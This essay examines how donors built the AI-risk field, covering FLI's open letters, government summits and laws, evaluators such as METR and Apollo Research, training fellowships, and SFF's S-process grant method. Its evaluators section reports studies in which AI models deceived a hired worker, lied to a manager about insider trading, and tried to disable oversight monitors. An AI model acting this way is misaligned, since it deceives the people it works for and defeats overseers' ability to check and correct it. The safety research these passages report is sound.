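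The reviewers were also more worried than before that some applicants were relabelling work they already planned to do as safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) notes that few of the winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all later progress. FLI had told finalists that asking for less than $100,000 would improve their chances, and some strong teams from leading universities withdrew.

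The competition had some influence on government funding. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that a military research programme on explainable AI was also connected to the grants, but had no evidence.

### The two statements of 2023

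OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days after GPT-4's release, FLI published a second open letter, which asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at first, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Few signers worked at the leading AI companies, and none of the companies paused.

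FLI was still a small team, but it no longer depended on small donations. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI's other income in 2023 was only $624,714, nearly all from one person, and Buterin's gift covered the rest of its costs.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published the other statement, a one-sentence call to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told The New York Times in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Keeping the statement to one sentence also allowed people who disagreed about pauses, licences and treaties to sign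 it.

More than 350 people signed the statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or in person, a sensible precaution because the Future of Life Institute's letter had briefly carried some forged names. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

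Neither organisation has published what its statement cost. Writing a sentence and sending several hundred emails is cheap, but CAIS also needed staff whose emails famous scientists would answer. Open Philanthropy had given it about $5 million in general support in late 2022. The statement, like Carter's study of the Soviet arsenal, was a small part of what donors had paid for.

### What governments did next

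Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the statement immediately, saying his government was looking at it very carefully. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports both examples in *AISN #28* (2023), where it also takes credit for changing the thinking of leaders in Britain and the United States.

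Some of that thinking had changed before the statement. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, five weeks earlier. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint announcement mentioned "existential threats". He announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June, eight days after the statement, but officials must already have been planning it when the statement came out. CAIS did contribute to what followed, as one of the main technical advisers on the science sessions.

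At the November summit at Bletchley Park, delegates from the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that the most advanced AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak said the meeting would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). The more lasting result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. It tests new models and employs many more technical staff than MIRI or FHI ever did.

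In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that required companies to report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had become more concerned about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain. National security was a stronger motive for much of what Washington did, including two steps that did not depend on any charity's statement. In the five weeks before the order, the National Security Agency announced a centre for AI security and the White House tightened its limits on chip exports to China (The Republic of Agora, 2024).

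These gains were easy to reverse. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute the same week, though it continued to study whether people could lose control of AI systems.

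### Evidence from small evaluators

Once officials accepted that AI might become dangerous, they wanted to know how dangerous existing systems were. Companies had the best information but also had products to sell, which created a role for independent evaluators.

METR, the best known of them, began as a project at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the project's staff tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found that it could not. In one exercise, however, it pretended to have poor eyesight and persuaded a hired worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI published the episode, and it became one of the most repeated stories about AI that year.

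In March 2025 METR introduced a measure that people could follow without a technical background. Its researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system they fitted a curve of this form:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

P is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. At the time, the best public system had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

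At that rate the horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. That month METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks have clearer instructions and easier scoring than most real jobs, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. METR had itself shown how misleading test scores can be. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly when they could use the AI tools of the time. Publishing a result that made AI look less impressive probably helped METR's reputation with people who distrust warnings about AI.

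METR's measurements soon reached politicians through *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. The AI Futures Project, a team of about five people, wrote it and used METR's trend as one input to the forecast. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, yet his administration continued to oppose most regulation of AI. The seismometers in Kazakhstan had likewise failed to change the Reagan administration's position on nuclear tests.

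Apollo Research, a London group founded in 2023, tests AI models for deception. At the Bletchley summit it showed a version of GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, using an illegal tip and then lying about it to its manager. In December 2024 it reported that five of six leading models schemed in at least one of its tests, for example by trying to disable a program that monitored them. Apollo's researchers had built the situations to tempt the models, and had often told them to pursue a goal at all costs, so the tests showed that the models could scheme but not how often they did so in ordinary use. Claims that an AI system might deceive its developers had rested mostly on arguments like Bostrom's until these tests produced transcripts that critics had to explain.

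Evaluators are still small groups, but they depend on AI companies for early access to models and on a few large donors for much of their money. Small donors now provide little of it. Epoch AI, for example, is a research group that tracks trends in computing power and AI progress. Its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That grant is more than three times what FHI received from its main sources between 2005 and 2016.

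### Small groups and AI law

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 would have regulated AI by use, with strict rules for uses such as choosing job applicants. A model with many possible uses did not fit this plan. In August 2021 FLI urged the Commission to cover general-purpose systems, and other groups made the same case. The French government, which was chairing negotiations between the member states, proposed rules for such systems in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared.

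ChatGPT then made the gap obvious. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the most general models with voluntary codes, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. They failed, and the final law requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. FLI had helped to raise the issue early, when few people were lobbying on it, but ChatGPT probably did more to get the rules passed.

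In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means it helps write the bill and campaigns for it. The political arm of CAIS was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Another was Encode, which Sneha Revanur had founded at 15. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their failure to take care led to a catastrophe.

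Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

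Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill from Wiener, SB 53, which Encode again sponsored with two other groups. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its rules on liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

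Belfield (2020) predicted some of this difficulty in *Activism by the AI Community*. Drawing on research about epistemic communities, he argued that experts persuade governments most easily when an issue is new and uncertain, the experts have access to decision-makers, and the decision is at an early, technical stage. AI researchers had all these advantages around 2015, but Belfield expected their influence to shrink as the terms of debate were settled and the subject became political. FLI advised on the EU's law at the early stage he describes. SB 1047 came later and threatened the interests of some of the world's richest companies, which have since begun spending heavily on elections. The bill's sponsors had to settle for transparency requirements that the companies could accept.

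### Resignations and public warnings

Some of the most effective warnings came from individuals and cost donors nothing. Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, name his growing concern as the core reason. Hinton explained it a little differently, saying that he was 75 and ready to retire, and that he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how his words affected Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

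People listened to Geoffrey Hinton because he was a prominent researcher who had built AI systems himself. MIRI's researchers had been making similar arguments for almost two decades, but journalists could dismiss them as outsiders without that experience. Donors can't create that kind of credibility, but they can fund research for him to cite when reporters call.

Less famous people had to give up more to be heard. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news website Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo and a dozen other current and former AI-company employees then called publicly for a right to warn about dangers. In 2025, a California law, SB 53, gave the state's AI workers a limited version of that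 right. Kokotajlo also founded the AI Futures Project and led the work on *AI 2027*.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety, so his accusation was harder to dismiss than the same accusation from an outside campaigner. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in September. It is too early to say whether his resignation will affect any law.

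### Would it have happened anyway?

The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation, and it accounts for most of the timing. FLI's two open letters provide something close to a natural experiment. The 2015 letter attracted thousands of signatures and a $10 million gift, but no government held a summit. The 2023 letter was front-page news within days. It was more alarming than the first, but the bigger change was that millions of people had by then used ChatGPT. Polling also supports this explanation. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a survey in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, and that survey was finished before CAIS published its one-sentence statement.

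ChatGPT does much less to explain why governments talked about extinction. People could have responded to it by worrying only about cheating, jobs, privacy or false news, and many did. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for a month in 2023 because of how OpenAI handled personal data and checked users' ages. Britain, which had DeepMind, FHI, GovAI and a similar centre at Cambridge, held a summit about catastrophic risk instead. The British government had already written in its national AI strategy of September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT, that it took seriously the long-term risk of advanced AI that did not share human aims. That month Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord at the United Nations. Sunak also wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit, but he could have sought it with a summit on investment, as France did in 2025.

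Rapid technical progress persuaded several of the most influential scientists to take the risk seriously. Hinton said in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He already knew the argument for worrying about them, having told *The New Yorker* in 2015, for a profile of Bostrom, that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. The problem had been described years earlier, and progress in AI changed his estimate of when it would arrive. Without FHI and MIRI, Hinton would probably still have become alarmed, but he would have found fewer researchers already working on what to do about it.

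Concern inside the AI companies also mattered, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could get a meeting with a prime minister when most campaigners could not. Critics suspect that the companies also liked warnings that made their products sound powerful. Whatever their motives, executives had picked up much of their account of the danger from a few dozen people who had been working on it since before the industry existed. Altman had praised Bostrom's book, and Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference. Amodei had reviewed proposals for the 2015 grants as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He championed 11 in the first round, and four eventually got money. Jan Leike had worked at FHI before he led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

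## How can a research field be built from very little?

The field of AI risk has grown from a few dozen people, who were worried before there was much of an AI industry, to two or three thousand. Donors paid for much of that growth by funding courses, fellowships and conferences. Open Philanthropy alone listed more than 1,310 grants, worth over $500 million, for building the capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. The effect of such spending is easier to judge in older fields, where the outcome is known.

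### Bioethics

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for precedents in field-building for Open Philanthropy, which had recently begun funding AI safety. He studied bioethics most closely. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but few wanted to spend time on it. From the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that doctors' usual practices did not settle. Scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, put further pressure on the profession.

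Theologians and philosophers began to work on medical ethics full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969. Two years later the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed expert advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these people had already studied the issues. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Doctors had written no textbooks for such a course, so teachers used one by two bioethicists.

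Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost funders $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. He takes a rough comparison with Europe from Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics. Dutch and British hospitals had the same new treatments, but medical societies there had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. If Baker is right, the American funders succeeded largely because American doctors had not kept that authority, and the same money would have achieved less in Britain.

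### Two fields that made enemies

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people who have just died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Companies preserved only about 250 people in its first half-century. Eric Drexler, who was later a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both ideas wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the nearest established sciences, cryobiology and chemistry.

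The scientists retaliated. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. The American government's large nanotechnology programme, set up in 2003, mostly excluded Drexler and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science.

Muehlhauser is unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have stalled simply because their goals are too hard or even impossible. The early AI-risk institutes also wrote for general readers before they had many technical results, yet AI-risk research still grew. Early publicity may do little lasting harm if the technology keeps improving.

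### A few large donors or many small ones

In the 1970s, conservative donors in the United States funded public-interest law firms to oppose liberal ones. They set the firms up by region. This tied each firm to local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention suited them. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz criticised nearly the whole effort. He told donors to rely less on business, move most of the work near Washington, and compete for students and ideas in the universities. Many conservative foundations took his advice. They cut grants for work he had criticised and funded groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers.

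Muehlhauser takes this history from the political scientist Steven Teles, who found that the older organisations changed late, if at all, so donors had to pay for new ones. Teles also describes one part of the movement that did well from early on. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for seminars that taught economics to judges and other law professors, and by 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. People attended because the seminars were interesting, and a professional network formed as a by-product.

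Those donors had help that existential-risk donors lack. Muehlhauser suspects that free-market economics spread after 1945 mainly because its policies favoured big business, which could afford to promote it. Nobody makes much money from preventing extinction, and AI companies have commercial reasons to oppose some of the rules that safety campaigners want.

Environmentalism is a closer match, because it often costs businesses money and many of its benefits are distant. Foundations gave early money to almost every American environmental group that started in the 1960s and early 1970s, but members and small donors eventually provided most of the support for the largest groups. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. For comparison, 2,171 people gave to the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025. Luck also helped the environmentalists. They had almost no part in writing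 the 1969 law that makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects, and only later noticed that they could use it to sue.

Muehlhauser concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. The John A. Hartford Foundation, for example, spent $451 million on such things to build up American geriatric medicine, with good results overall. He also concluded that fields differ enormously in who pays for them, how closely funders direct the work and how much outside events matter.

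The first conclusion can't be more precise than "often." Muehlhauser picked cases that resembled AI safety as it looked in 2016 and had good written histories, which fields that fail early rarely have. He also worked quickly, and aimed to spend less than ten hours on the legal movement. His cases show that ordinary methods can work, but a donor can't use them to estimate the odds of success.

### When a field can survive without its first backers

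Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried a more systematic approach, which Snodin described on the Effective Altruism Forum. They asked how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, or able to attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They chose ten fields, including AI, fusion power, RNA vaccines and meat grown from cells, and judged that eight were self-sustaining.

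Snodin and Kinniment counted quantum computing as a self-sustaining field in 1996 but not in 1993. In 1993 a few theorists worked on it with money meant for basic physics. The next year Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used codes, and by 1996 American government agencies were holding workshops and asking for research proposals.

The researchers recorded which of 29 conditions each field met in each year of its history. The conditions included early prototypes, a network of at least about five researchers in regular contact, and an absence of opposition from mainstream scientists. A field's factor count is the number of conditions it met in a given year. Fields with a count below about 13 were very unlikely to be self-sustaining, and those with a count above about 19 were very likely to be. The count also helped predict which fields would become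 self-sustaining the following year, though less reliably.

In the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining, it usually acquired funders who accepted a high risk of failure, practical designs, early prototypes and a network of researchers. Often it also had a key paper and rich or powerful people who wanted the technology. Many of the fields succeeded without a famous advocate, international competition or much popular appeal. Fields took a median of 18 years from their origin to become self-sustaining, ranging from 5 years for genetic circuits to 63 for cultured meat.

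Money alone was not enough. All eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders willing to accept failure, but so did the two unsuccessful ones, for a decade or more. Unlike those two, the successful fields also had early prototypes and did not face opposition from mainstream scientists. But two failures are very few to learn from, and one was atomically precise manufacturing, essentially Drexler's nanotechnology. Muehlhauser's and Snodin's warnings about antagonising scientists therefore rest partly on the same case.

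The factor count has other weaknesses. The same person judged both a field's conditions and the year it became self-sustaining, usually after 10 to 20 hours of reading, and may have favoured years when several conditions changed at once. Three of the 29 conditions, including having researchers available, are true of a self-sustaining field almost by definition. Still, the results give small donors a reason to look for whatever a young field lacks. If a field already has grants and conferences but nobody has built anything, another conference is probably a poor use of $50,000.

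AI safety may not yet be self-sustaining by this definition, about 21 years after MIRI turned to the subject. Coefficient Giving was on track to supply more than half of the philanthropic money Manifund expected for 2026, although companies and governments also employ many safety researchers.

### Courses and fellowships in AI safety

Training programmes are now the most common way to build the field, and some publish results. BlueDot Impact's 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, received 450 applications and offered 342 places. It cost about £440 per student. BlueDot later searched for the students online and surveyed them. It estimated that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024.

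MATS, a research fellowship, gives each participant a mentor from an AI company, a university or a safety organisation. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out the weakest applicants and scored the rest. About 600 people on the main technical track reached the final stage, and mentors then ranked those who had applied to them. Each fellow got housing, meals, travel, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10 percent have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus.

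*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar share, around 80 percent, among more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes. MATS was one of the nine, so the two figures are not independent. The compiler judged by eye who was working in the field, without a formal definition. More than 10 percent of the fellows went on to another fellowship, which suggests that some could not find a job or did not feel ready for one.

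| Programme | Intake | Cost per participant | Later working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 places for 450 applicants | about £440 | 36 percent, up from 5 percent at the start |
| MATS | about 120 offers for 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 | $27,000, plus housing, meals, travel and staff | about 80 percent of all alumni |
| Nine fellowships, including MATS | more than 600 people studied | varies | around 80 percent |

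BlueDot Impact now has more than 10,000 alumni. It advertises that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but "impactful" could describe many kinds of job. GovAI runs a similar programme for people interested in AI policy. It reports that in 2025 it took its largest group of year-long visitors so far, and that alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute, among other places.

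There is less evidence on programmes for other risks. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, and MATS (2026) added a biosecurity track to its autumn programme. That programme ended on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know where its fellows will go.

### Did the programmes cause these careers?

A programme that picks one applicant in 18 will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. The share of alumni working in the field is therefore weak evidence of the programme's counterfactual impact. BlueDot tried to separate the effect of its 2022 course from the effect of selection. Of the 105 people who entered the field after the course, 85 had already said they wanted to. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course.

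The course cost about £150,000. That is £1,400 per new worker if the course gets credit for all 105, £7,500 if it gets credit for 20, and £15,000 if half of those 20 would have entered the field anyway. Even the last figure is low compared with a year's salary. But BlueDot was judging its own work, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made people more likely to become interested in AI safety and brought new jobs. The last two figures may also understate the course's effect, because they give it no credit for the other 85 workers, many of whom said it had helped them find good jobs sooner.

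MATS asked its alumni more directly in 2024. Of those who answered, 49 percent were employed or interning in alignment work and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Asked about their publications, 10 percent said MATS had brought one forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months. Only 8 percent thought it had made a publication much better. These gains are useful but much more modest than the 80 percent figure suggests.

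Comparing the people a programme accepts with similar people it rejects would give better evidence. MATS could follow up the hundreds of applicants who reached its final stage in 2026 without getting an offer. A lottery among borderline candidates would be better still, because those admitted and those rejected would differ only by chance. Suppose a programme admitted half of 200 such candidates at random. If 60 of those admitted and 40 of those rejected were working in the field two years later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. That would be good evidence of a large effect, but a lottery of this size could easily miss an effect of 5 or 10 points.

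Even choosing fellows by lottery would not show whether the field had gained anyone. If there are only 50 vacancies, a fellow who gets one may have beaten another good candidate. In that case, the field gains only the difference in how well the two would have done the job.

### What people say brought them in

Another approach is to ask people already in the field what influenced them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked, or were interested in working, on problems that affect the long-term future, and asked in several ways what had been important in their path. It invited only people whom its staff or advisers considered especially promising. The survey can show what successful recruits credit, but it leaves out everyone who read the same books and joined the same student groups but went into other work.

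*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS and BlueDot, concludes that earlier programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people now working in AI safety. This conclusion relies partly on the funder's own surveys. The team has an obvious interest in it, but has also seen far more of these careers than outsiders have. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* notes that people often first encounter the subject outside courses and fellowships, through podcasts, videos and scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

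MATS also asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, though MATS concluded that alumni named connections and credentials more often, which is true of the other three answers combined. The distinction matters because a new skill adds to what the field can do, whereas a better CV may only help one candidate get a job ahead of another. References can still be valuable if they stop employers from hiring the wrong person.

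### How many people work in the field

Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot Impact, said in an October 2026 interview published by the organisation that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full-time on making AI go well. A September 2025 count of AI-safety organisations found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. That count missed many academics and several Chinese groups, which explains some of the difference between the two figures. Another count found about 373 safety staff at four leading AI companies, or 3.4 percent of their combined employees.

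BlueDot Impact, which described itself as a five-person team that had raised $34 million since 2022, wants 100,000 people working on AI safety by 2030. The number of workers in the organisations counted grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. If 2,500 people work in the field at the end of 2026, it would have fewer than 10,000 by the end of 2030 at that rate. To reach 100,000, the field would have to grow to about two and a half times its size every year. Governments and companies could hire on that scale, but charities running courses could not achieve that growth alone.

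### Too many beginners?

The most common complaint is that these programmes produce more beginners than anyone can supervise. An estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI-safety research fellowships that year, about as many as the whole field employed. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who said they had too few senior researchers to train new ones. Organisations therefore preferred people who needed little supervision, even when they had money to hire more. Many also expected AI tools to reduce the need for junior technical staff within two to five years, because experienced engineers were better at spotting when the tools had written bad code.

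Job advertisements also suggest that students who have just finished an introductory course have very little to apply for. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open positions at eight AI-safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6 percent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. However, eight organisations are a small sample, and many jobs never appear in public listings.

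Defenders of the programmes argue that alumni who start organisations create jobs for others, and about a tenth of MATS alumni have started one. They add that some of today's juniors will be mentors in a few years, and that MATS itself has gone from 20 mentors for 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24 to about 100 for 120 in 2026. However, mentoring somebody for three months is much less work than managing them for three years, so those 100 mentors are not equivalent to 100 managers with room on their teams.

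Programmes can also help people after the course ends. The managers MATS interviewed wanted standard evaluations from mentors whose judgement they trusted, four-week work trials, and placements in government offices for people going into policy. BlueDot supports people with quick grants. Landes (2026), in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, reported that most of the first 77 went to course participants and discussion leaders doing technical research. One reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected donors from Anthropic to bring in much more money soon, leaving the field short of good projects to fund. If so, training people now makes sense even though many cannot yet find a job, provided they are still interested when the money comes.

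### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

Critics also compare field-building to a pyramid scheme. If everyone recruits because bringing in two people seems better than working alone, nobody does the research. This worry has some basis. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and Erwan, in *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, offers to help its fellows start projects that bring more talented people into AI safety. Some researchers add that recruiters who have never done research give poor advice about it. People recruited through a field's own courses and contacts may also come to think alike, and McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports that insularity was one of the mistakes experts raised.

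The usual answer is that a few recruiters can bring in many researchers. BlueDot's 2022 course took about four months of staff time for admissions and logistics, not counting time spent writing the curriculum or leading discussions. If all of that came to two years of work, and the course brought in only ten people who would otherwise have done something else, they would make up for that time with about ten weeks of useful work each. Comparing this to a pyramid scheme would be fair only if most recruits went on to recruit others, but most of the jobs that alumni report are in research or policy.

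The reply is weaker if time is short, because a student who needs three years of training cannot help with a danger that arrives in two years. Donors who expect AI to become dangerous that soon should prefer career-change programmes for experienced engineers and officials to introductory courses for undergraduates.

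## How do small funders choose grants, and how well have the grants turned out?

A donor who has decided what kind of work to fund, such as career-change programmes, still has to choose among the applicants. Few small donors have time to read hundreds of applications, so many let somebody else choose. Selection methods differ mainly in how many people have to like a project before it gets money, and the most elaborate one requires only a single enthusiastic supporter.

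### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes most of its grants through the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, funders, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, agree on four to twelve "recommenders" for each round. The recommenders read the applications and meet several times, and the funders make the final decisions.

Recommenders do not vote yes or no. They state how much good the next dollar to each applicant would do, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. In the 2021 version of the software, the value fell in a straight line unless the recommender chose a curve:

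value of the next dollar = v × (1 − x ÷ L)

Here v is the value of the first dollar, x is the amount the applicant has already received, and L is the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The funder rates the recommenders in the same way, by stating the value of letting each of them direct another dollar. Recommenders then discuss their biggest disagreements and revise their numbers.

Finally, the software hands out the budget $1,000 at a time. At each step, it picks the recommender the funder most wants to trust with the next $1,000 and gives the money to the applicant that recommender currently values most. It then updates all the values, so nobody pays for something a colleague has already funded.

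Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, equally. The applicants are a DNA-screening laboratory, an AI policy group and a theorist with an unusual idea, and each could use up to $150,000. To keep the example short, the software allocates $50,000 at a time. The table shows the value of a dollar in an applicant's first, second and third $50,000.

| Applicant | Ruth | Omar | Average of the two |
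|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 5 | 6, 5, 3 | 8, 6.5, 4 |
| Policy group | 9, 7, 6 | 5, 4, 2 | 7, 5.5, 4 |
| Theorist | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 1 | 3.5, 3, 0.5 |

Ruth goes first and gives $50,000 to the laboratory, and Omar gives $50,000 to the theorist. Ruth then funds the policy group, and Omar funds the theorist again. On her last turn, Ruth funds the laboratory again. Omar now values another $50,000 for the theorist at 1, so he gives his last share to the policy group, where he values it at 4. Each applicant ends up with $100,000. A committee that averaged the two sets of scores would have given the laboratory and the policy group $150,000 each, and the theorist nothing.

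Ruth thinks the theorist's work is worthless, but giving it zeros does not stop Omar from funding it. She has to change his mind in the meetings or persuade the funder to trust him with less money. If the funder let Ruth direct $250,000 and Omar only $50,000, the theorist would get $50,000.

### What a single enthusiast can do

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intended this result. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about.

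This helps unusual ideas. Suppose twelve recommenders judge independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of seeing the merit of a good but strange proposal. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent, while the chance that a majority do is close to zero. But it also helps bad ideas. If each recommender has a 5 percent chance of falling for a worthless application, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will. Real recommenders talk to one another, which probably prevents some of these mistakes but also talks people out of some good, eccentric proposals. A worthless project only wastes money, but a harmful one can do damage even if just one recommender supports it, a more serious problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

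An enthusiastic recommender matters less when money is plentiful. If funders offer more than recommenders can spend well, the recommenders work down their lists to projects they consider only slightly better than nothing, as happened in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $9.6 million round in late 2021.

Applicants can also gain by asking for more than they need. Suppose an applicant's first dollar is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at L, the most the recommender believes the applicant could use. If the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, the applicant gets half of L. That is $50,000 if the recommender believes the applicant could use up to $100,000, but $100,000 if the applicant has described some use for $200,000, even if its best work is the same in both cases. Recommenders can gain by understating their interest. Omar likes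 the laboratory too, but if he expects Ruth to pay for it, he can give it a lower value and save his budget for projects that only he supports.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. Six of the twelve recommenders were in the Main Track. Three in a Freedom Track looked for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and three in a Fairness Track looked for ways AI could help people with little power. All twelve could fund applications from any track. SFF also created an artificial thirteenth recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which used the average of everyone's values.

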